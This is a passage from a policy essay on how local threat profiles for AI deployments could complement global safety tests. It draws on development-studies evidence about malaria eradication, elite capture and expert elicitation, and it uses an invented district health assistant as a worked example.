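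Most of sub-Saharan Africa never joined the full campaign because planners thought the region wasn't ready, which qualifies Ireri and colleagues' account of the programme as a failure in much of Africa. Nájera and colleagues write that nobody knew at the start how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and that delegates raised this objection in 1955. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa* (2015), a commentary in *Malaria Journal*, argues that other approaches were available in the 1950s, but that nobody encouraged Africa to look beyond the official ones. A single standard can therefore fail a place by leaving it out, much as a safety test does when it omits a language.

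The rigid plan was only one cause of the failure. In 1963, the US stopped contributing to the WHO's special malaria fund, having provided more than 85 percent of the money. Resistance to insecticides and drugs would have been a serious problem even for a more flexible programme. Still, Nájera and colleagues point out that China eliminated malaria from most of its territory with a strategy that partly ignored the WHO's instructions and relied on local health services to find and treat cases.

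### Copied institutions

Governments can also import institutions. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe countries that copy the laws, agencies and procedures of well-run states without gaining the ability to do what these are for. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that have evolved to scare off predators by looking dangerous. A ministry can similarly satisfy donors by having the right organisation chart.

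Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use Uganda as an example. An international index gave its anti-corruption laws a nearly perfect score, but corruption remained widespread because officials often didn't enforce them. They think such copying persists because outsiders can easily check whether a law or an agency exists, but checking whether it works is slow and difficult. A government therefore gets credit for reform as soon as it passes a model law.

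They recommend starting from a problem that people in the country want to solve, trying several small remedies and keeping what works. This resembles choosing tests from local threats. The approach depends on local people judging their own problems well, and evidence from participatory development is mixed on whether they do. The theory is also hard to test, because it is easy to call a failed reform mimicry afterwards.

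An AI safety institute could become a copied institution if it ran the same tests as its British or American counterpart but couldn't make companies fix the problems it found. Local threat profiles could also be copied. If a regulator required every clinic to submit one, many busy clinics would probably fill in a template and change the name at the top. These profiles would look local but list somebody else's threats, making them less useful than a well-made global default.

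### Technologies that travel well

Some technologies have worked almost everywhere with little change. The best example is probably the smallpox vaccine, which helped eradicate the disease by 1980. The virus was much the same everywhere and lived only in humans, whose immune systems respond to the vaccine in similar ways. Manufacturers did make one important change, freeze-drying the vaccine so that it could survive tropical heat.

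The campaign that delivered the vaccine was much less uniform. Nájera and colleagues report that its planners had learned from the malaria programme. They fitted each national programme into the country's own health system and culture, and gave staff principles and examples of methods rather than orders. Smallpox was also easier to eradicate than malaria, so flexible management doesn't fully explain the campaign's success. But the campaign shows that a standard product can work well when people decide locally how to use it.

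Other vaccines have been less universal. A vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, came into use in the US in 2000. Of the bacterium's more than 90 types, it protected against seven that together caused most of the serious cases in American children. It left out types 1 and 5, which caused many serious cases in Africa and Asia, and manufacturers added these to later versions. The original vaccine still prevented many deaths in poorer countries, because several of its seven types were common there too.

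Mobile phones spread quickly through poor countries too. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), Jensen studied fishermen in Kerala, India, who began calling ahead to find out which markets had buyers. Before they had phones, they often threw away fish in one town while buyers in another went without. Once they could call, this waste almost disappeared, the fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent, and consumers paid about 4 percent less.

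In Moscona and Sastry's terms, the difference is how much of a technology depends on its context. Some traits of a crop variety, such as higher yield, may be useful everywhere, while others help only against particular pests. A phone call depends very little on context because the callers supply the content, in whatever language they like. Phone companies still had to adapt how they sold the service, for example by offering prepaid credit to people without bank accounts. The smallpox vaccine had a highly specific target, but that target was the same in every country.

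Safety tests also vary in how well they work in different settings. A model's ability to help someone design a dangerous virus depends little on where the question comes from, although its safeguards may be weaker in some languages. A test of medical advice is more like the pneumococcal vaccine, because some questions will be useful almost anywhere but others will reflect the illnesses, medicines and clinics the test's writers had in mind.

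### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

In AI, the counterpart of a seed is the model. An evaluation is more like a field trial, in which breeders grow a variety to see how it performs. Most of the evidence from development studies therefore applies more directly to models than to evaluations. It gives reason to expect a model to work less well in conditions its developers know little about, as Gabriel and colleagues found when small models answered clinical questions in Hausa. It doesn't show that an evaluation written elsewhere gives wrong results.

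The finding about where inventors direct their efforts applies best to AI testing. People who write AI tests also know local threats better than distant ones, and they have easier access to nearby data and experts. Their lists therefore probably give too much weight to familiar threats, even if nobody intends this. But the size of the bias could be very different from that in agriculture. Climate confines many pests to one region, whereas many of the threats from a widely used model exist wherever people use it. Moscona and Sastry's figure of 15 to 20 percent therefore doesn't show how much harm AI tests miss.

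Unsuitable tests also do harm in a different way from unsuitable seed. A farmer who plants the wrong variety loses part of the harvest and can see the loss. A test for the wrong threat may give an accurate result, and it does harm only if someone later treats that result as proof that the system is safe for a purpose the test didn't cover. This mismatch may go unnoticed for longer, because a test that nobody ran can't produce a failing score. It is also harder to study. Moscona and Sastry could detect mismatch in seeds because it reduced the number of varieties that crossed borders, but a ministry can download a safety score whether or not it is relevant.

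However, tests are easier to combine than seeds. A farmer usually must choose one variety for each plot, but a health office can rely on the developer's tests for biological weapons and spend its own small budget on testing answers to questions about feverish infants. Much of the damage in the malaria programme came from using one method to the exclusion of others. A global default would do similar damage if regulators or donors accepted only its results, or if it left no money for other tests. Otherwise, the evidence supports adding local tests much more strongly than dropping global ones.

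The evidence from agriculture also doesn't cover comparability, one of the main advantages of global defaults. A test score is less useful if nobody else runs the same test, whereas a farmer's maize is just as nutritious when the neighbours grow a different variety.

The malaria programme's measurements are a closer guide to AI testing than its insecticide. The WHO's experts advised countries on when to stop blanket spraying. Campaign managers complained that the guidance was too vague, so the experts provided figures. There should be fewer than 0.5 new infections a year per 1,000 people, a limit they later lowered to 0.1. Health workers should test the blood of more than 10 percent of people in malarious areas each year, and fewer than 5 percent of the samples should be positive. The experts insisted that local experience and the capacity of local services should still guide the decision,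 but managers soon treated the figures as thresholds for moving to the next phase.

The same percentage could mean different things in different places. A district that mostly tested healthy people living near a road could find that fewer than 5 percent of its tests were positive while malaria continued in remote villages. The pass mark for an AI safety test could mislead people in the same way, even if its writers warned that it was only one piece of evidence.

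Moscona and Sastry's formula would also need changes to work for AI threats. Biologists largely agree on how to divide pests into species, but threats have no such natural units. Korean *jeonse* fraud could count as its own threat or as one example of fraud, and the choice would change the score. The formula also counts every pest equally, so one that destroys a tenth of the harvest matters no more than one that spoils a few leaves.

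Another difficulty is that the formula treats both lists alike. Suppose a developer tests for nine threats and a clinic faces four, three of which are on the developer's list. The mismatch is 0.5, as in the maize example. If the developer adds 27 threats that the clinic doesn't face, the mismatch rises to 0.75, although the clinic is no worse off. A more useful figure for the clinic would be the share of its own threats that the developer leaves out, which is one in four in both cases. If the missing threat is incomplete advice about infants, and this accounts for half of the harm the clinic expects, the developer's tests miss half of that harm. The clinic would need a threat profile to work this out.

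## How can a local threat profile be drawn up?

To draw up a threat profile, a district health office must identify what could go wrong with its AI assistant, then estimate how likely and how harmful each problem would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call these two steps scenario building and risk estimation, and argue that both are necessary. The office needs the estimates to divide its budget among the scenarios, but they are misleading if the worst scenario is missing.

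Ireri and colleagues suggest four methods. Scenario planning and process analysis mostly help to find threats, while reference class forecasting and expert elicitation mostly help to estimate them. Ireri and colleagues had catastrophes in African countries in mind, but a single organisation could use smaller versions of these methods.

### Starting from known harms

Ireri and colleagues recommend working backwards from harms that have already happened. An analyst traces how a past harm came about, in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and looks for points where an AI system could make it worse. If the analyst finds a plausible one, they study that threat in detail and testers write evaluations for it.

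Suppose that, before the district had an AI assistant, an infant died of malaria because a community health worker treated the fever at home and missed the signs of severe illness. An assistant might have prevented this death, but it might also cause similar ones, because a worker who gets a confident answer may stop looking for danger signs.

The analyst then applies Ireri and colleagues' two criteria for a severe risk, that the harm would be sudden and would not have happened without AI. A health office would need to relax both, because deaths from bad advice come one at a time and some would happen anyway. It could compare the harm with and without the assistant. If workers alone miss danger signs in 20 of 100 serious cases, and workers with the assistant miss them in 12, the assistant is an improvement, but the 12 remaining misses are still worth testing for.

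Past harms are a poor guide to new ones, as Ireri and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a district that relies only on its records will miss the threat of voice-cloning fraud if it has never had a case.

### Scenario workshops

In scenario planning, people imagine several plausible futures and check whether their safeguards would work in each. Ireri and colleagues want local communities to take part so that the scenarios resemble people's lives. The health office might invite health workers, parents, a clinic nurse and a technician from the phone company. Suppose the office's main safeguard is a rule that workers phone the nurse when in doubt. The group might find that this works in an ordinary week but fails when floods bring down the network or when forty workers are phoning the same nurse during a measles outbreak.

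Workshops can also reveal harms to people who never use AI. Where few people are online, AI-generated falsehoods may still spread by radio, text message or word of mouth, and outside organisations may use AI to make decisions about people without their knowledge.

The method is cheap and works without an internet connection, but it doesn't produce numbers. Ireri and colleagues also consider it weak at identifying gradual decline, such as health workers losing the habit of examining a child themselves. IMDA did something similar for AI when experts from each country named their main concerns about bias, although they spoke for whole countries rather than for one deployment.

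### Process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering, where analysts have used it mainly for systems such as nuclear power plants. They treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted the method to AI. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the parts of the system that somebody can control.
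2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each instruction, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

An AI assistant's place in the diagram depends on the rules for using it. Rismani and colleagues point out that an assistant that only supports a decision becomes a controller in practice if an organisation requires staff to follow it. If the health office tells workers to do what the assistant advises, the assistant controls which infants go to the clinic. Its instruction is "take this child to the clinic now", and its feedback is the worker's description of the child.

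*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a checklist of six ways in which an instruction can be unsafe. For the health workers' assistant, the results might look like this:

| Problem with the instruction | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The worker describes a danger sign, but the assistant doesn't mention the clinic | The model misunderstands a phrase that mixes two languages |
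| Incorrect | The assistant sends the family to a clinic that has closed | Nobody has updated the list of clinics |
| Mistimed | The instruction arrives after the worker has left the house | The message waited for a signal |
| In the wrong order | The dose comes first and the danger signs come last | The designers copied the layout of a drug leaflet |
| Prolonged | The assistant keeps asking questions after the worker has reported a danger sign | The designers set no rule for when to stop |
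| Stopped early | The line drops after the name of the medicine | The screen doesn't show that the answer is incomplete |

The health office in turn controls the assistant by choosing its settings and deciding whether to keep it, so it needs feedback too. If the server recorded an answer as delivered as soon as it was sent, the office's monthly report would show no cut-off answers, however many infants they affected. A regulator who relied on that report would also miss them. Rismani and colleagues found this kind of feedback missing between teams responsible for different parts of a system in all their case studies.

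The team tried the method on three real AI systems: a Dutch warning system for sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian system for dosing insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months, and few clinics could do the same. The team checked the hazards it had identified against the literature and with experts, which is a weaker test than comparing them with failures that later occurred.

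Language models may reduce the work involved. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at working through the checklist systematically. But someone still has to give the model local facts, such as that the line drops.

### Forecasting from similar cases

In reference class forecasting, an analyst chooses a group of similar past cases, finds out how often they went wrong, and adjusts that rate for how the new case differs. This counters people's common tendency to expect their own projects to go better than most. If 9 percent of calls to the district's old telephone advice line dropped, the health office could start with 9 percent as its estimate of dropped calls for the assistant, then raise it because the assistant's answers take longer.

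The choice of past cases can decide the result. A health app in the capital might lose only 1 percent of its connections, and an analyst who used it for comparison would barely notice the threat. The method also works badly when records are scarce or the technology is very different from earlier technologies, and both are common with AI.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, use past rates in a related way to model AI-assisted cyberattacks (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). They first estimate the risk from attackers with little or no AI, relying heavily on historical rates and case studies, and then ask experts how much AI would add. To check whether their reviewers were paying attention, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it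 was only one expert in a field with unusually good records.

### Pooling expert estimates

When there are no good records, analysts can ask experts. In structured expert elicitation, each expert gives a range for an unknown quantity instead of a single number. In the version developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, each expert gives three percentiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest figure, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest.

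The experts also answer calibration questions whose answers the analysts already know. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the expert's lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as this expert did. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. Analysts multiply the two scores and use the product to weight each expert's estimates.

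Suppose three people estimate what percentage of the assistant's answers about feverish infants will break off before the danger signs. (A real panel needs at least four people.) Each has answered ten calibration questions:

| Expert (invented) | True answers in each of the four intervals | Calibration × information | Weight | Estimate (5th, 50th, 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse supervisor | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 × 1.0 = 0.83 | 66% | 3, 10, 30 |
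| Network technician | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 × 1.3 = 0.40 | 32% | 10, 20, 35 |
| Paediatrician in the capital | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 × 2.0 = 0.03 | 2% | 2, 5, 10 |

The paediatrician gave narrow ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them, so the paediatrician's estimate gets a weight of only 0.02. The analysts pool the opinions by averaging the probabilities. The nurse thinks there is a 50 percent chance that more than 10 percent of answers will break off, the technician puts it at 95 percent and the paediatrician at 5 percent. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50 percent. With the performance weights, it is 0.66 × 50 + 0.32 × 95 + 0.02 × 5, or about 63 percent. The pooled median estimate is that about 15 percent of answers will break off, with a range from 3 to 33 percent.

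Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, used this method in Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Rwanda to estimate which foods make people ill. Panels of nine to twelve unpaid experts answered ten calibration questions in video interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, then had two weeks for the real questions. Every expert was overconfident, and none reached the usual minimum calibration score of 0.05. The weighted pools scored 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ten questions to set the weights and judge the pools.

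The panels also attributed about half of the illness from chicken meat in Burkina Faso to meals eaten outside the home, but about a fifth in Ethiopia. Sapp and colleagues note that this difference, which a regional average would hide, fits the role of street food in the two countries. They also report that experts with more experience or knowledge of a field don't seem to judge uncertainty better, so a health office shouldn't choose its panel by seniority alone.

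Few people understand both AI models and rural clinics, so Ireri and colleagues propose dividing the work. AI experts would estimate what a model can do and how its abilities will change, while local health officials, conflict analysts and other specialists would estimate the consequences. For the health office, an AI engineer might estimate how often the model leaves out danger signs, and nurses might estimate how often such an omission would keep a sick infant from the clinic.

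This seems sensible, but the two groups must have the same event in mind. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who each estimate a small part of a scenario may imagine different versions of it, and that the combined result may not describe anything that could really happen. If the engineer is thinking of clear questions in English and the nurses are thinking of hurried ones in two languages, multiplying their estimates will give a meaningless number. A joint discussion before the final estimates would help, as in Murray and colleagues' own procedure, where experts estimate alone, discuss the results, and then estimate again.

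Their procedure takes experts up to a month of part-time work to build one model of one type of attack. They also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, but it tended to rate AI as less useful to attackers than the human experts did. Using it in place of local experts would be risky, since a model with little information about a district may also have little about its threats.

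### Choosing a method

Ireri and colleagues match the methods to five problems that are common in African countries:

| Problem | Recommended method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and simple scenario planning | Desk research and public databases are enough |
| Poor internet access | Scenario workshops | People can meet in person and trace indirect harms |
| Few technical specialists | Divided expert panels and community workshops | Local experts can contribute without knowing how AI models work |
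| A weak state | Process analysis | It reveals where inspection, enforcement or coordination would fail |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling, which combines several methods | It can include grievances, armed groups and distrust of the security forces |

For weak states, they would also multiply the benefit of any safeguard by the chance that the authorities will carry it out. If a regulator has a 30 percent chance of enforcing an order to withdraw a faulty assistant, the health office should count on only 30 percent of the order's benefit.

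The health office has at least three of these problems. Ireri and colleagues advise starting with light assessments and going deeper only for the most severe risks. The office could therefore hold a one-day workshop, run the six-part checklist on the instruction that matters most, and take rough figures from the old telephone line. It would need an expert panel only where a better estimate could change the ranking.

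This matching is a reasoned proposal, and Ireri and colleagues don't report a trial of it. For hybrid threat modelling, they rely on a guide from a security training company. The other methods have better support, but mostly from other settings. Murray and colleagues have tried past rates and expert panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks, a threat that crosses borders. Rismani and colleagues have tried process analysis on particular AI systems, two of them medical projects in rich countries. Kaberuka and Johnson (2023), in *A Case Study in the Application of STPA-sec and CHASSIS*, applied a security version of process analysis to health care in developing countries, but not to AI. The African expert panels were about food. Nobody appears to have published a full threat profile that combines these methods for one AI deployment in a poor country.

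### Data that could check the estimates

Public databases of AI incidents are an obvious source of evidence. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD. Volunteers supply the database mainly with news articles, while the monitor uses language models to sort news reports.

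Both databases have large gaps. A database can include a harm only after someone has noticed it, recognised that AI was involved, recorded it and reported it. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to favour sudden, dramatic events that English-language media cover. They think the databases would probably never include a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that three countries account for 60 percent of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public database. Slow harms are also hard to find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report.

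The totals are hard to interpret even where coverage is good. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data typically reflect people's reporting habits more than the number of harms. For example, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 estimate came from only twelve database entries, and almost all of the increase must have come from three entries that described broad patterns instead of single cases.

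Incident counts are also hard to interpret without usage data. If reports double from 10 to 20 while the number of users triples from 10,000 to 30,000, the rate of reported harm falls by a third. But Mengesha and colleagues found that usage figures are missing or private for most types of AI harm, so analysts sometimes have to combine partial sources. To estimate how many people are exposed to fraud with cloned voices, for example, they could combine a census with a survey of who receives scam calls. This works only in countries that run such surveys. Official fraud statistics are incomplete too, because they leave out victims who never go to the police.

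Health statistics are scarce in many of the places that need them most. Ireri and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1 percent of the world's health data comes from African countries. Some published figures are expert opinions. *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* used the judgments of 94 experts to work out how much of each illness came from food. For one bacterium, three regions had too few experts, so a global panel made the judgments instead. An analyst who uses such figures to check a local panel may only be comparing one group of experts with another.

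A health office's best data will often be its own. During a month-long trial, it could count the questions workers ask, compare the answers the server sent with those that reached the phones, and ask clinics how many infants arrived late. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for deciding what to count, which is the number of harmful events in a given period among a certain group in a certain situation. The office might count how many answers to questions about feverish infants break off before the danger signs each month. An expert panel could estimate this number before the trial, and the office could then compare the estimate with the actual count.

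### What a finished profile contains

Governments publish ranked lists of threats. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite as an example, plots dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid by likelihood and impact. A small organisation could likewise sort its own threats into broad bands of likelihood and impact. If it has better figures, it can follow Murray and colleagues and multiply the number of times something goes wrong by the chance that this leads to harm and by the size of the harm.

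Part of the health office's profile might look like this, with invented figures and about 5,000 questions a year about feverish infants:

| Threat | Who is exposed | Faults per year | Chance that a fault causes harm | Expected harm per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer breaks off before the danger signs | Infants in villages with a weak signal | 750 (150 to 1,650) | 1 in 250 | 3 deaths or lasting injuries | Expert panel and old call records |
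| The assistant misreads a mixed-language question about a dose | Patients whose health workers mix languages | 100 (20 to 400) | 1 in 50 | 2 serious illnesses | Nurses' review of trial answers |
| A lost phone exposes patients' records | Patients with conditions that carry a stigma | 10 (5 to 15) | 1 in 5 | 2 breaches of privacy | The district's record of lost phones |
| An update changes the medical advice | All patients | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

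Ranking the threats takes judgment as well as calculation, because somebody has to decide how a breach of privacy compares with an illness. The profile should name the people who made that decision. It should also describe how each harm would come about, what safeguards already exist, who could fix the problem, and where the experts disagreed. Threats that the office leaves to the developer's tests, such as help with biological weapons, should go on a separate list to show that the office considered them.

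"Unknown" is a legitimate entry in a threat profile. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. A threat marked "unknown" may still deserve a test, since even a small test could show whether the problem is common or rare.

The profile also needs a date and a list of events that would make it outdated. Rismani and colleagues found that AI systems can become dangerous when retraining, updates or new uses outpace the safeguards around them. The health office should therefore review its profile whenever the developer changes the model or workers start asking about something new, such as snakebite.

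## Can local judgments about threats be trusted?

Much of a threat profile consists of people's judgments, but a local leader can steer a workshop towards private interests, and an expert can be confident but wrong. Researchers have tested some possible safeguards, although mostly in village development and expert forecasting rather than AI.

### Who speaks at the workshop

Development agencies have consulted local people for decades, so their experience is a good guide to who would take part in a threat workshop. Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed almost 500 studies for the World Bank in *Localizing Development*. They found that participants tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than other people, and were more often men. Decisions about resources typically reflected the preferences of these elites. This *elite capture* tended to be worse in places that were poor, remote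 or unequal, or where few people could read. A district health office may need local knowledge most in these places.

When a few powerful people capture a local consultation, the result can still look like agreement. Mosse (1993), in *Authority, Gender and Knowledge*, describes a farming project in western India on which he was a consultant. Project teams asked villagers to map their land and discuss their problems in public meetings. Very few women came, because they were busy weeding and custom kept them out of public spaces such as schools. In one case, a village head wanted the contract for a school building, and that interest came across as the community's need for education.

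A workshop about the health workers' AI assistant could go wrong in similar ways. Supervisors might complain that workers ignore the assistant's advice, while workers might not admit in front of their supervisors that they can't understand it. The organisers can also influence the answers. Mansuri and Rao found only a few studies of this, but in those, villagers often told facilitators what they thought the facilitators wanted to hear. A visitor from an AI safety organisation might therefore hear much more about deepfakes than about dropped calls.

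Cooke and Kothari's book *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001) criticizes participation more broadly. According to Christens and Speer's review essay *Tyranny/Transformation* (2006), the editors argue that funders keep control of decisions while consultation makes those decisions look local. They also argue that group meetings can reinforce inequalities among participants, and that participation has become so popular that agencies no longer consider alternatives. A second book, *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?* (2004), accepts much of this but argues that participation can still shift power where the state responds to its citizens.

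Mansuri and Rao provide some support for both books. They found that local projects work best when a responsive state backs them, but also that the World Bank's project documents were strikingly similar from country to country, with passages often copied from one to another. Compulsory threat profiles could end up being copied in the same way.

### Safeguards against capture

Participation had modest benefits. In the few studies that compared community-managed infrastructure with similar government projects, community involvement, closely supervised by the agencies in charge, seemed to improve both construction and upkeep. Community health groups had almost no effect by themselves, but when they were combined with trained staff or better clinics, deaths of mothers and infants fell more than with those investments alone. A threat profile may similarly achieve little unless somebody has the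 means to run the tests and fix the problems they reveal.

Some of the strongest evidence supports secret voting. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports an experiment in 250 Afghan villages that were choosing development projects. Half of the villages, selected at random, voted by secret ballot. In the other half, an elected council decided after public meetings. Elites had less influence over the choice in villages that voted, and villagers there were more satisfied. Beath and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in Indonesia, where voting also raised satisfaction but didn't change the type of general project that villages chose.

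A health office could easily let its workers rank threats by secret ballot, but they could rank only the threats on the list. In the Afghan experiment, the council drew up the list of options in both groups of villages.

Bringing in more people seems less effective. Sheely (2015) studied an environmental organisation in Kenya that encouraged citizens to attend a local planning meeting. Attendance rose considerably, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects that the citizens or the organisation wanted.

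Reserved places have a better record. Mansuri and Rao report broadly positive effects from quotas for women and disadvantaged groups in Indian village councils, partly because the quotas gave politicians a reason to serve those groups. *Empowering Women*, Beath's study of 500 Afghan villages, found that a programme requiring women's participation increased their mobility and their part in earning income, but didn't change their role in family decisions.

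Mosse suggests separate sessions for groups such as women, and he would delay any public ranking of problems until project staff know the community better. His advice is sensible and comes from experience, but he doesn't compare the results with those of joint meetings. Using several independent panels is also only a plausible safeguard. If two panels that have never met both rank cut-off answers first, one village head is unlikely to have arranged it.

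### When governments choose the threats

Governments sometimes treat dissent or minority speech as a danger. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 listed 31 risks, starting with violations of those values, and directed developers to test for them with at least 2,000 questions. This has the form of a locally derived test, but a chatbot could do well on it by refusing to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

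Internet laws can have the same effect. In December 2022, Russia extended its ban on "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" to material for adults, including online material. A national threat profile that followed this law could list ordinary health advice for gay people as a harm.

Default lists are open to political pressure too. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that organisations in many countries use.

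Requiring every entry in a profile to say who would be hurt and how would partly guard against misuse. "Damage to the national image" would fail this requirement, but a government could still claim that criticism causes riots. Independent review might help, but Mansuri and Rao found that local oversight works best where higher-level institutions also function well, and they consider judicial oversight, independent auditors and free media necessary. These institutions are weakest where political misuse is most likely. Mansuri and Rao also found many cases in which governments used decentralisation to tighten central control, so a local office's signature alone doesn't make a profile trustworthy.

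Nobody appears to have tested a safeguard against this kind of misuse. Writing profiles for single deployments rather than whole countries would at least give a ministry fewer opportunities to write one list for everybody. Refusing to use local profiles wouldn't prevent censorship, since governments can censor AI systems without them.

### Rare and unfamiliar threats

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport. Asked for the longest the drive could take, the colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a trip that took 60 and raises the answer to 65. A health worker will likewise remember last month's dropped calls more easily than a measles epidemic fifteen years ago, and has no memory of a virus made with AI. A purely local ranking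 could therefore leave out the most severe threats.

Asking scientists helps only partly. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 how many people in the UK would die of the disease by the end of the year. The median answer was 30,000 among the experts and 20,000 among the public, but the official count was just over 75,000. A local panel could easily underestimate a disaster that hasn't started, since these experts underestimated one that was already under way.

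However, people may overestimate a threat once somebody mentions it. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. In one experiment, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110 percent.

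Whoever writes the first list therefore has a lot of influence, because threats on it may get too much weight and omitted threats get none. A panel could make its own list first, then check the developers' lists for anything it missed. As Friedman recommends, it should also compare several explanations for a harm instead of judging them one at a time.

The office or its funder could also reserve a minimum share of testing for severe threats, whatever their local rank. Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. This precedent makes a minimum share plausible, but it doesn't show that one would work for AI, whose inner workings are too opaque for most such guarantees. A minimum share also can't protect against severe threats that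 nobody has imagined.

### Overconfident experts and small panels

The officials in Friedman's study were overconfident. When they thought a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Some officials spent about two minutes reading a warning about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they started, and this improved their judgment. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. Officials who read the warning scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. But even the warned officials did worse on average than if they had answered "50 percent" to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

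Calibration questions are the best-supported safeguard for expert panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 panels of 4 to 21 experts. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy, but most panels had at least one who did. Giving more weight to better performers beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels, even on calibration questions not used to set the weights. Cooke developed the method himself, but the evidence for it is still much stronger than for most of the other safeguards.

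The same study suggests that a small panel can work, because the benefit of weighting depended less on the number of experts than on the quality of the best one. But *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks*, a study of conservation forecasts, warns that estimates can easily be biased if they come from too few people or too narrow a group.

Even well-calibrated experts may be unable to answer some important questions about AI. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind Morgan's talk, distinguishes topics on which experts can make informed predictions from those on which they can't. Morgan becomes more doubtful as questions move from well-tested science towards human behaviour. A technician can use call records to estimate how many answers will break off, but it is much less clear that anyone can predict how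 far health workers will trust the assistant in two years, even someone who does well on calibration questions about malaria.

Morgan also prefers to show the range of expert opinion rather than combine it, because an average may represent nobody's view. A health office still has to rank its threats. It could rank them by Cooke's weighted estimate and print each expert's estimate beside it, since wide disagreement is itself a reason to run a test.

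Discussion among experts can improve or worsen their judgments. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of New Zealand bays, compared estimates from before and after a workshop and found evidence that meeting as a group can reduce overconfidence. But Friedman cites other research in which like-minded groups became more extreme. To challenge an expert's answer, Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out conflicting findings. Sometimes the expert has forgotten a study and changes the answer, but more often explains why the study is unreliable. This practice seems worth copying, although the evidence is one researcher's experience.

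### Should a profile be public?

A published profile could help an attacker by showing where a system is weak. If the health office announced that lost phones expose patients' records, a thief might start looking for its phones. Touzet and colleagues point out that how developers should share the results of risk modelling is still unsettled. There is also little direct evidence on how much attackers would gain from a threat profile.

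The UK publishes its National Risk Register but keeps the fuller assessment behind it classified. A health office could similarly publish its threats and their ranking but withhold details such as which phones lack passwords. Many of its threats involve no attacker. Publishing that a phone line drops, for example, gives nobody anything to exploit.

Secrecy would also make the other problems harder to detect. Patients can't object that a profile leaves out their main concern if they have never seen it, and journalists can't expose a profile that lists criticism of the government as a threat. If the office withholds part of its profile, someone independent of the office should be able to read all of it. This arrangement is plausible but untested for AI.

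### Do the authors of global defaults judge better?

The people who write global defaults are open to the same objections. Employees of AI developers decide which dangers their own company must test for, and testing for more dangers takes more time and money. A village head who chose the tests for his own building project would be suspected of bias for the same reason, though this conflict of interest doesn't prove bad faith.

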